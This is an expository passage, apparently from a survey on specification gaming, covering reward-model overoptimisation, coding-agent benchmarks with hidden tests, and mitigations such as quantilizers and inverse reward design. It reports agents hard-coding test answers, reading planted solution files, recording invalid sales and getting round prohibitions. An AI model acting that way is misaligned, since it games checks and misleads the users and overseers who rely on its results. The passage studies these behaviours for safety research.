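Reinforcement learning against an ensemble of five reward models still exploited errors that all five shared. In the human preference data for an assistant, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries of posts doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

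The reward models in an ensemble may all be wrong in the same way far from their training data. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble of *n* models grows, the result of optimising its average score approaches the result of optimising the models' expected score, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. If that expected score is biased towards lists, adding more models of the same kind only makes the preference for lists more consistent.

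### Collecting new comparisons during training

New human judgements can correct shared errors, because people can compare the long summaries and endless lists that the search has produced. Developers can collect these judgements in rounds and fit a new reward model each time. Gao and colleagues extended their curve to predict the benefit. If *k* rounds together cover a distance *d*, and each new reward model is as reliable near the current chatbot as the first was near the original, they raise the gold score by β × *d* × log *k* more than one round would. Three rounds would add about 1.1β*d*, and nine rounds about 2.2β*d*.

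*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested such rounds with a gold model. The decline shrank as the reward models improved, but the gains began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remained. Restarting each round from the original chatbot was the most robust approach, though it left less room for optimisation.

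## Test suites as a measure of working software

Judging a chatbot's answer takes a person, or a model fitted to people's judgements. A program is easier to check, because anyone can run it. Programmers write *tests*, which give the program an input and compare its output with the correct one. The share of tests passed is a proxy for whether the program does everything its specification requires. This proxy works fairly well for code that people write, since a programmer whose code passes every test has usually built the behaviour the tests are meant to check.

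A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands, so it can keep changing the code and rerunning the tests until they all pass. Developers also reward such models for passing tests during training. Agents now write more code than anyone can read, so the tests are often the only check on it.

### Thirty programs with two sets of tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 30 programming tasks for measuring how far visible tests overstate the quality of an agent's work. The tasks range in size from a parser for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code in the researchers' reference version, to the core of an operating system, at about 110,000.

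For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some skeleton code and an average of 59 visible tests, each checking one feature. A second suite, which the agent never sees, has an average of 93 tests that use the same features together. For a database, for example, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test combines all three in one query. The specification requires the features to work together, and the reference program passes both suites.

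The gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. A program that passes every visible test and 35 per cent of the hidden ones has a gap of 65 percentage points.

Nearly all the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden scores. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

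Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some suites are also small. The database task has 11 hidden tests, so a single test moves its score by about nine points.

### Longer search and a compiler that looked up its answers

In every run, an outer program prompted the agent for successive versions and chose which to develop further. Zhao and colleagues tried three strategies: refining a single version, refining it while keeping the best so far, and branching out from the highest-scoring versions. None was reliably the safest. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had its largest gap when the program kept the best version so far, while OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest with branching.

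Longer searches did not reliably close the gap either. With Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started fairly small and grew in the later steps. An earlier experiment by the same team, on speeding up small programs for graphics chips, shows the trend more clearly. The proxy was the speed of a program run by itself, and the goal was faster training of a whole neural network that used it. The share of tasks that showed a gain on the proxy but not on the goal rose from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100.

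In the most extreme case, the task was to write a compiler that translates C programs into instructions a machine can run. During one search, Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It also wrote a 2,900-line program that recognised each visible test and returned a stored answer. That program passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search used only the visible score, so it selected this program over the real compiler.

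### Gaming or unfinished work

Most of the gap, which Zhao and colleagues call a measure of reward hacking, did not come from programs like the fake compiler. Deliberate exploits were rare in the selection of programs they inspected. Far more often, an agent had written separate code for each feature and nothing to connect the pieces. One database could join tables and could group rows, but could not group rows by a column from the joined table.

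An honest programmer's code could also pass visible tests more often than hidden ones. Suppose every feature works alone, and any two features have a 90 per cent chance of working together, independently of other pairs. A test that combines three features depends on three pairs and passes 73 per cent of the time. A test that combines five depends on ten pairs and passes 35 per cent of the time. If the visible tests check single features and the hidden tests combine five, the gap is 65 points, and it grows as programs gain features and the hidden tests combine more of them. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Countdown-Code* that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking.

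The results for weaker models support this reading. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had larger gaps. If gaps came mainly from skill at finding loopholes, the stronger models should have had larger gaps, as the larger networks did in the traffic simulator. The gaps Zhao and colleagues found seem more likely to come from models that can satisfy one simple test at a time but can't design a large program. A small gap doesn't always mean that a program works, since a program that does nothing fails both suites and has a gap of zero.

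A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests on the *SpecBench* task and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. This gap appeared even though the compiler had never been optimised against these tests. In almost all its failures, it accepted an invalid program that it should have rejected. Its developers had used a different suite of more than 900 C programs, all of them valid, so nothing had pushed the agent to handle invalid ones.

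The gap is therefore a good measure of how far a visible score overstates a program's quality, but a poor measure of gaming. Someone who needs a working database is let down whether or not the agent gamed the tests, but the remedy depends on the cause. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task it rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely moved. More informative tests help an agent that can do the work but doesn't know what is missing, and do little for one that can't build the program.

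### More exploits after training in reasoning

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) examined models' behaviour directly instead of inferring it from scores. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users would not want.

Three of the settings involve coding. Two use programming problems, easy and hard, in which one test has the wrong expected answer. In the third, a file meant to describe the task is empty, but the checker accepts any answer in the right format. The other five have little to do with code. A sales agent short of its quota can record invalid sales, a customer-service agent can ask only satisfied customers for a rating, and an email assistant can hide a message that recommends a rival assistant. In two multiple-choice settings, the prompt shows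 that a wrong or harmful answer will score well.

Every leading model they tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. To find out why, the researchers compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for correctly solving problems with checkable answers. The exploit rate rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 per cent in relative terms, so a rate of 20 per cent would become 26 to 54 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, perhaps because this kind of training uses a lot of code.

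Some of the increase reflects greater ability. Before the training, some models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit anything. The researchers had no access to the training runs, so they could not tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits or had only taught a style of reasoning that leads to them. Letting models reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way exploited more at high effort than at low, but for three the error bars overlapped.

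Khalifa and colleagues show one way that training can produce the behaviour. In their arithmetic puzzle, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also tamper with the files that define and check the puzzle. When they trained eight models on it by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. They then trained the other models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, which had cheated unprompted in 1.2 per cent of them, before applying reinforcement learning again. Several of these models now learned to cheat, and one eventually cheated on 96 per cent of puzzles.

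For those models, reinforcement learning strengthened a habit that was already present but rare. The habit also spread to ordinary programming problems. A language-model judge flagged as gaming 41 per cent of the worst model's solutions that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 per cent before any of this training.

### Better programmers that game more when stuck

Stronger models had smaller gaps in one study, and more training led to more exploits in the other. These results can both be true because the comparisons were different. Zhao and colleagues compared models of different ability on *SpecBench* tasks, where honest work can earn full marks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared the same model before and after one kind of training, in settings where honest work scores less than the exploit. Better programming skills remove the need for a shortcut in a *SpecBench* task, but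 they can't produce a correct program that passes a wrong test.

Suppose an older model can solve half of its tasks honestly and games 20 per cent of the rest, which is 10 per cent of all tasks. A newer model can solve 80 per cent honestly and games 40 per cent of the rest, which is 8 per cent of all tasks. Users see less gaming from the newer model, although it is twice as likely to game a task it can't solve honestly.

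On this account, models should game more on harder tasks, and two studies found that they do. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave models puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, along with an easy way to cheat. Most models cheated more as the puzzles got harder. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models difficult tasks from three large open-source projects. Each task was based on a change that the project's developers had later made. Gui had removed every copy of the solution, but nearly all the models searched for one, mostly on the hardest tasks and typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Some of the actions that Gui counts as searching, such as listing the installed software, also have innocent uses.

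Training in reasoning doesn't always make reward hacking worse. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested models on a simple boat race, where the agent earns points for crossing certain tiles but the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one tile. A reasoning version of Qwen3 worked out the purpose from the layout and completed laps, scoring 48.4 on a hidden measure of progress. The version without reasoning scored −9.1, or 22.0 when the prompt told it to complete laps. But training smaller models directly on the visible score in games like this did not improve the hidden score and sometimes lowered it.

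### What each method of detection misses

Hidden tests expose a program that has memorised its answers, and nobody has to judge motives. But they can't distinguish gaming from honest failure, and they may be too weak to catch incorrect code. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 7.8 per cent of all fixes proposed for SWE-bench, a widely used set of real software bugs, passed the benchmark's tests but failed the developers' own full suite.

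Fu and colleagues use stricter checks for agents that repair live systems. After the agent finishes, hidden checks measure speed and errors under fresh traffic for three minutes. They also restart the service or trigger the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. Finally, they look for damaged data and changes the agent was not meant to make. An agent that silences an alarm by turning customers away would fail. Before using each task, the developers had other agents try to cheat on it, and confirmed that doing nothing also fails. This takes far more work than an ordinary test suite, and the set has only 20 tasks.

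Deliberately wrong tests give a clearer sign of gaming. If a test contradicts the specification, a program can pass only by violating the specification, so false alarms are rare unless the agent reasonably believes that the test is right and the specification is out of date. The method does not detect other kinds of gaming, and it no longer separates recent models well. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four recent models on ImpossibleBench, a set of such tasks, and each model gamed between 78 and 100 per cent of the tasks.

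Another approach is to plant a loophole and record whether the agent uses it, which gives an exact record without a judge. In the games that Roth, Samanta and colleagues adapted, the loophole might be a file containing the answer or a bug in the program that enforces the rules. Twelve models used a planted loophole in 17 per cent of runs on average, ranging from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. The method detects only the use of planted loopholes. It can also count innocent behaviour as cheating, since an agent may open a file out of curiosity and a weak player may trigger a bug by accident. Accidents are unlikely to explain most cases, because a model that had cheated in one game almost always cheated again in later ones.

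Language-model judges can read a record of the agent's work and detect exploits that nobody anticipated, but they make more mistakes. Khalifa and colleagues measured agreement between their judge and human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Zhao and colleagues cite a test with 54 kinds of exploit in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63 per cent.

Belenky and colleagues report error rates for judges on a large collection of command-line tasks. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5 per cent of honest runs, the judges caught 62 per cent of gamed runs when they could read the agent's reasoning, and 44 per cent when they saw only its actions. A small detector that the researchers trained for the purpose caught 83 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the judges on a similar set of examples, and cost roughly a ten-thousandth as much to run. The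 detector depended even more than the judges on the written reasoning.

A 5 per cent false-alarm rate is a serious problem when gaming is uncommon. If agents game 50 runs in 1,000, a judge that catches 62 per cent of the gamed runs finds 31 of them and wrongly flags about 48 honest runs, so most of the runs it flags are honest.

### Rates in the models of late 2026

Most of the models in the two May 2026 studies now have successors. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni tested more recent models on 89 practical command-line tasks. They put each task's solution and tests in a folder the agent could reach, recorded whether it opened them, and varied how much the prompt warned against doing so.

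| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | Warned of an information leak | Told to avoid solution and test files | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

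The rates without a warning probably overstate deliberate gaming, because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The lack of a prohibition is a much weaker excuse when the prompt asks for the intended solution.

These rates also depend heavily on the type of test, so a single gaming rate for a model means little without the task. Four of the same models gamed at most 2 per cent of tasks in EvilGenie, another set of coding problems. GLM-5.2 used the planted files more than the other three but gamed the impossible tasks least. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) likewise found gaming in most runs of one task and in no run of another, which used mathematics contest problems. GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 instances per run and Kimi K3 0.8,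 compared with 0.3 and 0.1 for two GPT models.

A newer model can behave worse than its predecessor. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6* describes the GPT-5.6 models as more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, in one of the company's tests GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases when it faced a difficult or impossible task, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

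*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the model may have recognised the planted loophole as a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a broader comparison with a more modest result. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

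### Warnings and permission to stop

The vague warning in the table roughly halved the rate for four of the five models, and the specific ones almost eliminated it. The vague warning is the most realistic, because a designer who could describe a loophole could usually close it. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often after the vague warning. That increase may be chance, since each condition had fewer than 90 runs, but the warning did not help. GLM-5.2 got around the most specific ban in one run. It had been told not to read the folder's contents, so it ran the programs there instead, much as the happiness-maximising AI moved from one banned drug to the next.

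Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried letting models skip a task or give up. In the setting with the empty file, telling models to skip any task they could not do cut fabricated answers to 7 per cent for Grok 4 and below 3 per cent for every other model. A command for giving up worked less well on problems with a wrong test. Across the three coding settings, the option to give up greatly reduced exploits by models from OpenAI and xAI, but had no effect on other models or slightly increased their exploits. Forbidding the specific exploit reduced it in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which started at a low rate. This nearly eliminated invalid sales but was less effective at stopping models from exploiting wrong tests.

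Results for Anthropic's models are just as uneven. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the company's tests, gives the share of impossible tasks that each model gamed, with and without an instruction not to:

| Model and task | No instruction | Told not to game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, using a computer's screen | 13.3% | 3.8% |
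| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer's screen | 24.0% | 31.6% |

Asking an agent to review its own work is no more dependable. Zhao and colleagues had an agent check for gaming whenever its score improved. With this check, the share of optimisations that helped only the proxy fell from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent on graphics-chip programs, but rose from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent on a set of algorithm-design problems.

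Instructions are even less effective when the model is rewarded for gaming. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that prohibitions delayed and reduced the behaviour during reinforcement learning but did not prevent it. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle, prohibitions suppressed cheating, but the stricter wording also reduced the model's rate of honest solutions to zero. Penalising the model for tampering with the files worked better, because honest success kept improving.

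The best result came from removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning began. Cheating then stayed close to zero, and the model solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles. The researchers could find every cheating example because the arithmetic is trivial to check. For a large program, a developer would have to find such examples with hidden tests or a judge, and would miss some.

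## Limiting the search and treating the proxy as evidence

Repairing a proxy requires finding the cases it gets wrong. A designer who can't find them all can still limit the damage by searching less hard, treating the proxy as evidence about a goal it only partly describes, or considering only options that resemble known good ones.

### Good enough instead of best

*Mild optimisation* means not trying to get the highest possible score. The simplest version is a *satisficer*, which accepts any option above a threshold. In the example with a million options and one badly overrated exception, about 50,000 options score above 95, including the exception, and a satisficer with that threshold could choose any of them. Arbital therefore describes mild optimisation as inadequate on its own. A satisficer might also build a maximiser, since that is an effective way to pass almost any threshold.

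Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* as a more precise alternative. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea, which works as follows:

1. Choose a base distribution that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them.
2. Rank these actions by their proxy score.
3. Keep the top fraction *q* of the distribution.
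4. Draw one action at random from what is left, in the original proportions.

When *q* is 1, the quantilizer imitates the base. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that the base could produce.

Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base. The quantilizer discards the lower-scoring actions and divides the remaining probabilities by *q*, so no action ends up with a probability above *p*(*a*)/*q*. If *c*(*a*) is the harm an action does, which is never negative, then

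expected harm ≤ Σ (*p*(*a*)/*q*) × *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × expected harm under the base

This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If an action drawn from the base causes a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 times. The worst case occurs when every disastrous action is in the top 1 per cent.

The million options show what happens as *q* shrinks. The base here picks every option equally often.

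| *q* | Chance of picking the exception | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 95 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 99.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 99.9 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 99.0 |
| 0.00001 | 10% | 90 |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 0 |

A smaller *q* improves the typical pick but increases the risk in proportion. Here, almost all of the benefit has arrived by the time *q* falls to 0.01. A designer who doesn't know how bad the exceptions are can't tell how small to make *q*.

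Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected proxy score under the same limit on harm. A method that made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base does would break the limit if all the harm came from that action. Within the limit, a method scores highest by raising the highest-scoring actions to exactly 1/*q* times their base probability, as a quantilizer does. Best-of-100 selection also makes no option more than 100 times as likely, but its picks average 99.0 in this example, slightly less than the 99.5 from a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01.

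### Ten thousand choices in a row

The guarantee covers only one choice. A system that makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. The base would have had a 1 per cent chance over the same number of choices.

The result can be far worse if the harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the base picks either with equal probability. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the record as a program. With *q* = 0.5, no single trade becomes more than twice as likely as under the base. But the trades together could be certain to spell out a dangerous program that the base would produce with a probability of one in 2^1,000,000. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm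 for sequences of decisions, but it assumes that separate decisions cause harm independently, which is false in this example.

A designer can restore the guarantee by ranking complete sequences and drawing one from the top fraction, but this can improve on the base only slightly. Suppose a job has 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and the base gets each one right half the time. The base averages 500 correct, and the top 1 per cent of its complete runs average only about 542.

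### Harm in the base distribution

A quantilizer can also multiply harm that people already do. If 1 in 500 human actions in the base is seriously harmful, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may choose harmful actions up to a fifth of the time. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes how hard it is to find a base that a designer could sample many times without getting a bad result.

Ordinary actions may be a problem for a quantilizer even if they are harmless on average. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, divides the true reward into the proxy and a part that the proxy leaves out. Suppose the omitted part is worth +100 for half of ordinary actions and −100 for the other half, so that it averages zero under the base. If the proxy favours the second half, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 loses 100 points from the omitted part on every action,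 because it no longer takes the beneficial actions that offset the harmful ones.

The guarantee is therefore useful only if the proxy can underrate an action by no more than a limited amount. If the omitted part is never positive and averages −*k* points under the base, a quantilizer loses at most *k*/*q* points to it on average. With *k* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1, that is 5 points. Carey proves that if the proxy can underrate actions without limit but overrate them only by a limited amount, either pure imitation or pure maximisation has the best guarantee. If it can be wrong without limit in both directions, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

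Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using 380 to 3,835 recorded human attempts at each. In one, the proxy measured how far a hopping robot leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximise this fell over. In another, an agent scored highly at pinball by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want.

The quantilizers beat the maximisers on the true reward in all three games. However, only one quantilizer, with *q* = 0.01 on the hopping robot, did much better than imitating the human players. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, but these quantilizers were neural networks that learned from a limited set of recordings and only approximated the exact method.

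### Lava on an unfamiliar map

A quantilizer uses the proxy as written but limits how much the agent relies on it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind.

Their example is a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer expects only dirt paths and grass, so the reward favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the designer never considered. A robot that follows the written reward literally may drive through it.

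The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on the maps they have in mind:

probability of writing a reward ∝ e^(*β* × true value of the behaviour it produces on the design map)

A higher *β* means a more reliable designer. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the possible true rewards from the written one. The design map has no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it explain the written reward equally well. The robot therefore learns a lot about the true reward for dirt and grass but nothing about the true reward for lava.

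Uncertainty alone does not make the robot careful. Suppose it assigns each square of lava an equal chance of being worth −10, 0 or +10 points. A short cut crosses two squares of lava, and a detour loses 1 point.

| Route | If lava is worth −10 | If 0 | If +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | −20 | 0 | +20 | 0 | −20 |
| Detour | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A robot that maximises average reward across the possible reward functions takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample some of these functions and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which is the detour.

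The worst case has to be measured against a reference point, because adding a constant to a reward doesn't change what the designer wants. If the designer sets the value of one action to zero under every possible reward, the robot will choose that action unless another is better under all of them. Of the several reference points the researchers tried, the average behaviour on the design map worked best, so the robot defaulted to behaviour similar to what the designer had expected.

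### Results on maps with and without a lava sensor

In the experiments, the design maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps included 5 per cent lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, the method reliably kept it out of the lava. The method also helped when two sensors whose readings had always matched gave different readings for lava, one identifying it as the target and the other as grass. The robot could not determine which sensor the designer had meant to rely on, so it went to a target that both identified.

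A harder version had no lava indicator, only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. When the designer fitted the reward directly to these readings, the method worked almost as well as before. All the methods did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to give lava one of these three labels, so it sometimes labelled lava as a target, and the robot no longer had the data that would have shown the square to be unusual.

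Worst-case planning also avoids good surprises. A robot that has never seen a pot of gold will avoid it just as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer about unfamiliar cases will be essential.

The method also can't infer a reward that is not among its candidates. The experiments considered only weighted sums of features, and if the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, there might be no weighted sum that described what the designer wanted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this restriction by allowing the true reward to take any form for which the agent can do the Bayesian calculation, but somebody still has to supply the candidates. In the traffic simulator, an agent could avoid blocking the ramp by recognising that the designer might have meant short journeys, but only if journey time was one of the candidates.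 Liu and colleagues' worst-case method showed the same weakness in that simulator in 2026.

### Narrow concepts

When a designer teaches a concept by example, a learner usually looks for a simple rule that fits. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* proposes asking for a simple rule that also accepts as few cases as possible. Suppose the examples are 3, 5, 13 and 19, and the counterexamples are 4, 14 and 28.

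| Rule | Simple? | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | Yes | Infinitely many numbers, including −1 and 9^999 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Yes | 9 numbers |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | Fairly | 7 numbers |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | No | The examples themselves |

A search for the largest member of the category never ends under the first rule, and finds 19 under all the others.

Arbital's main example is an AI that must make a burrito that is safe to eat. Showing it a burrito poisoned with botulinum as a counterexample may teach it to avoid botulinum but not ricin, and a designer can't list every poison. A narrow rule excludes every poison if none of the good examples contained any. The rule has to apply to the burritos themselves rather than to pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

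The AI can also be conservative about its methods. If asked for a burrito, for example, it can buy ingredients and cook them instead of assembling one from molecules. If the task requires an unusual step, the AI can show that step to a person before taking it.

### What counts as close

Taylor's *Learning a concept using only positive examples* defines closeness mathematically. A new way of making burritos is unnatural to the extent that it makes some burrito much more likely than the ordinary process does. Limiting how many times more likely any burrito can become limits expected harm, by the same calculation as for a quantilizer.

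*Conservative classifiers* applies the ratio to individual judgements. The system trusts its classifier about case *x* with probability

min(1, *d* × probability of *x* in training / probability of *x* in use)

and otherwise asks a person. If trusting the classifier on training cases does at most one unit of harm on average, the expected harm in use is at most *d* units.

For example, let *d* be 10. If a certain kind of human smile makes up 50 per cent of the training cases and 40 per cent of the cases in use, the system always relies on the classifier for it. If molecular smiley faces had a one in a billion chance of appearing in training but make up 10 per cent of the cases in use, the system relies on the classifier for them only once in 10 million times. This suits the problem of optimisation well, because the more often a search produces a case that was rare in training, the less the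 system relies on the classifier for it.

But the ratio depends on how the system describes each case. If the description includes the date, every new case is later than all the training cases, and the system rejects almost everything. Stuart Armstrong made a similar objection using example burritos that all have exactly the same level of radioactivity, but only some of which contain metal. A system that learns from them rules out ordinary burritos with slightly different radioactivity, but it does not rule out a burrito containing tiny metal machines.

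Raw physical similarity is no better as a measure of closeness. A commenter on Taylor's post argued that if closeness means having atoms in similar positions, the vast majority of arrangements near a good burrito would be toxic. A useful measure has to count only the differences that matter, and a designer who could fully specify those would already have most of the intended concept. The measure of closeness is therefore a proxy too. It may still be better than the original proxy, since a designer can often tell which features matter without knowing how each should affect the score. Closeness was easy to measure for the glider wings of 2025 because there were only six numbers to compare.

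According to Arbital, a powerful search might find loopholes in the definition of "conservative", though there is some hope that the idea is simple enough to have none. If the definition is too strict, the system may be unable to make anything new, because any new cooking method produces burritos that the old methods rarely produced.

In a 2016 comment on Arbital, Paul Christiano questioned whether the approach adds much. He argued that if the designers have a process that can identify a burrito given enough time, a learner rewarded by that process can earn its reward by making clear examples, without built-in conservatism. If they have no such process and only hope that the AI will extend the concept as they intended, he felt "hopeless" about the plan. Narrow concepts could still be useful where a reliable check exists but is too slow to use on every case.

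### An imitator that can't rule things out

Taylor's ratios, like the KL penalties used to train chatbots, compare a new system with some trusted behaviour. Designers rarely know the probabilities of that behaviour, so they train a model to imitate it and compare the new system with the model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this substitution can remove the protection the comparison is meant to provide.

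Suppose a person would never press a certain button, and a good imitator gives that action a probability of one in 1,000. This is an excellent prediction, but an agent that always presses the button diverges from the imitator by only log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, while its divergence from the person is infinite. Training makes an imitator unlikely to miss things the person does, but doesn't stop it from giving some probability to things the person never does.

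Cohen and colleagues prove that new situations make this worse, at least for an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and favours those with short programs:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the person behaves. Now add a clause: "but once event *E* happens, do whatever earns the most reward".
2. If *E* and the reward are simple to describe, the clause adds only a short piece of program, so the imitator gives the altered hypothesis only somewhat less weight at the start.
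3. Until *E* happens, both hypotheses make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight.
4. When *E* happens for the first time, the imitator still takes the altered hypothesis seriously, and an agent can follow it at little cost in divergence.

If the clause takes 20 bits, the altered hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the original. An agent can then switch to maximising reward for a one-time penalty of about 14 nats, however long it acts afterwards. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not happened yet, and the researchers prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

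A quantilizer gives more protection in this example than a budget of 14 nats. With *q* = 0.01, it could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million plan to at most one in 10,000, provided it chose the whole plan at once. If it did choose that plan, it would still cause harm that the person would never have caused.

### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The open model Mixtral played the student and was also the teacher's base policy. The researchers gave the agent a fixed divergence budget for the whole conversation, which is stricter than the usual penalty.

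With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and this empty reply counted as neutral, earning half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns, because after several silences Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only part of the time. Another language model rated the original teacher above the trained one in 85 per cent of comparisons at 10 nats and 89 per cent at 20.

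A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to settle on behaviour that the base would show in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student who had said "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the base's model of it. Silences were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, which suggests that developers should limit total divergence rather than divergence per word.

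The theorem has weaknesses as a prediction about real systems. Nobody can run the ideal imitator it describes, which Cohen and colleagues call the main limitation of their negative results. They argue that the ideal represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry as real models become more careful. The theorem also proves that a harmful policy that incurs little penalty exists, but it does not show that training would find it. Training did find the silent teacher, but silence is simple in itself, so the experiment does not confirm the theory's claim that policies with nearly the highest reward tend to be simple.

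The argument does not favour every other measure of distance either. If designers limit the total difference in probabilities instead of KL divergence, only the actions that maximise the proxy become more likely, even when the base is a perfect copy of the person. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action the base gives zero probability.

### Asking for help in new situations

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator that builds on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The imitator keeps every hypothesis about the person that is still plausible and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns it. It asks the person for help with whatever probability is left over.

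| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Call a colleague | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Press the button | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 20% |

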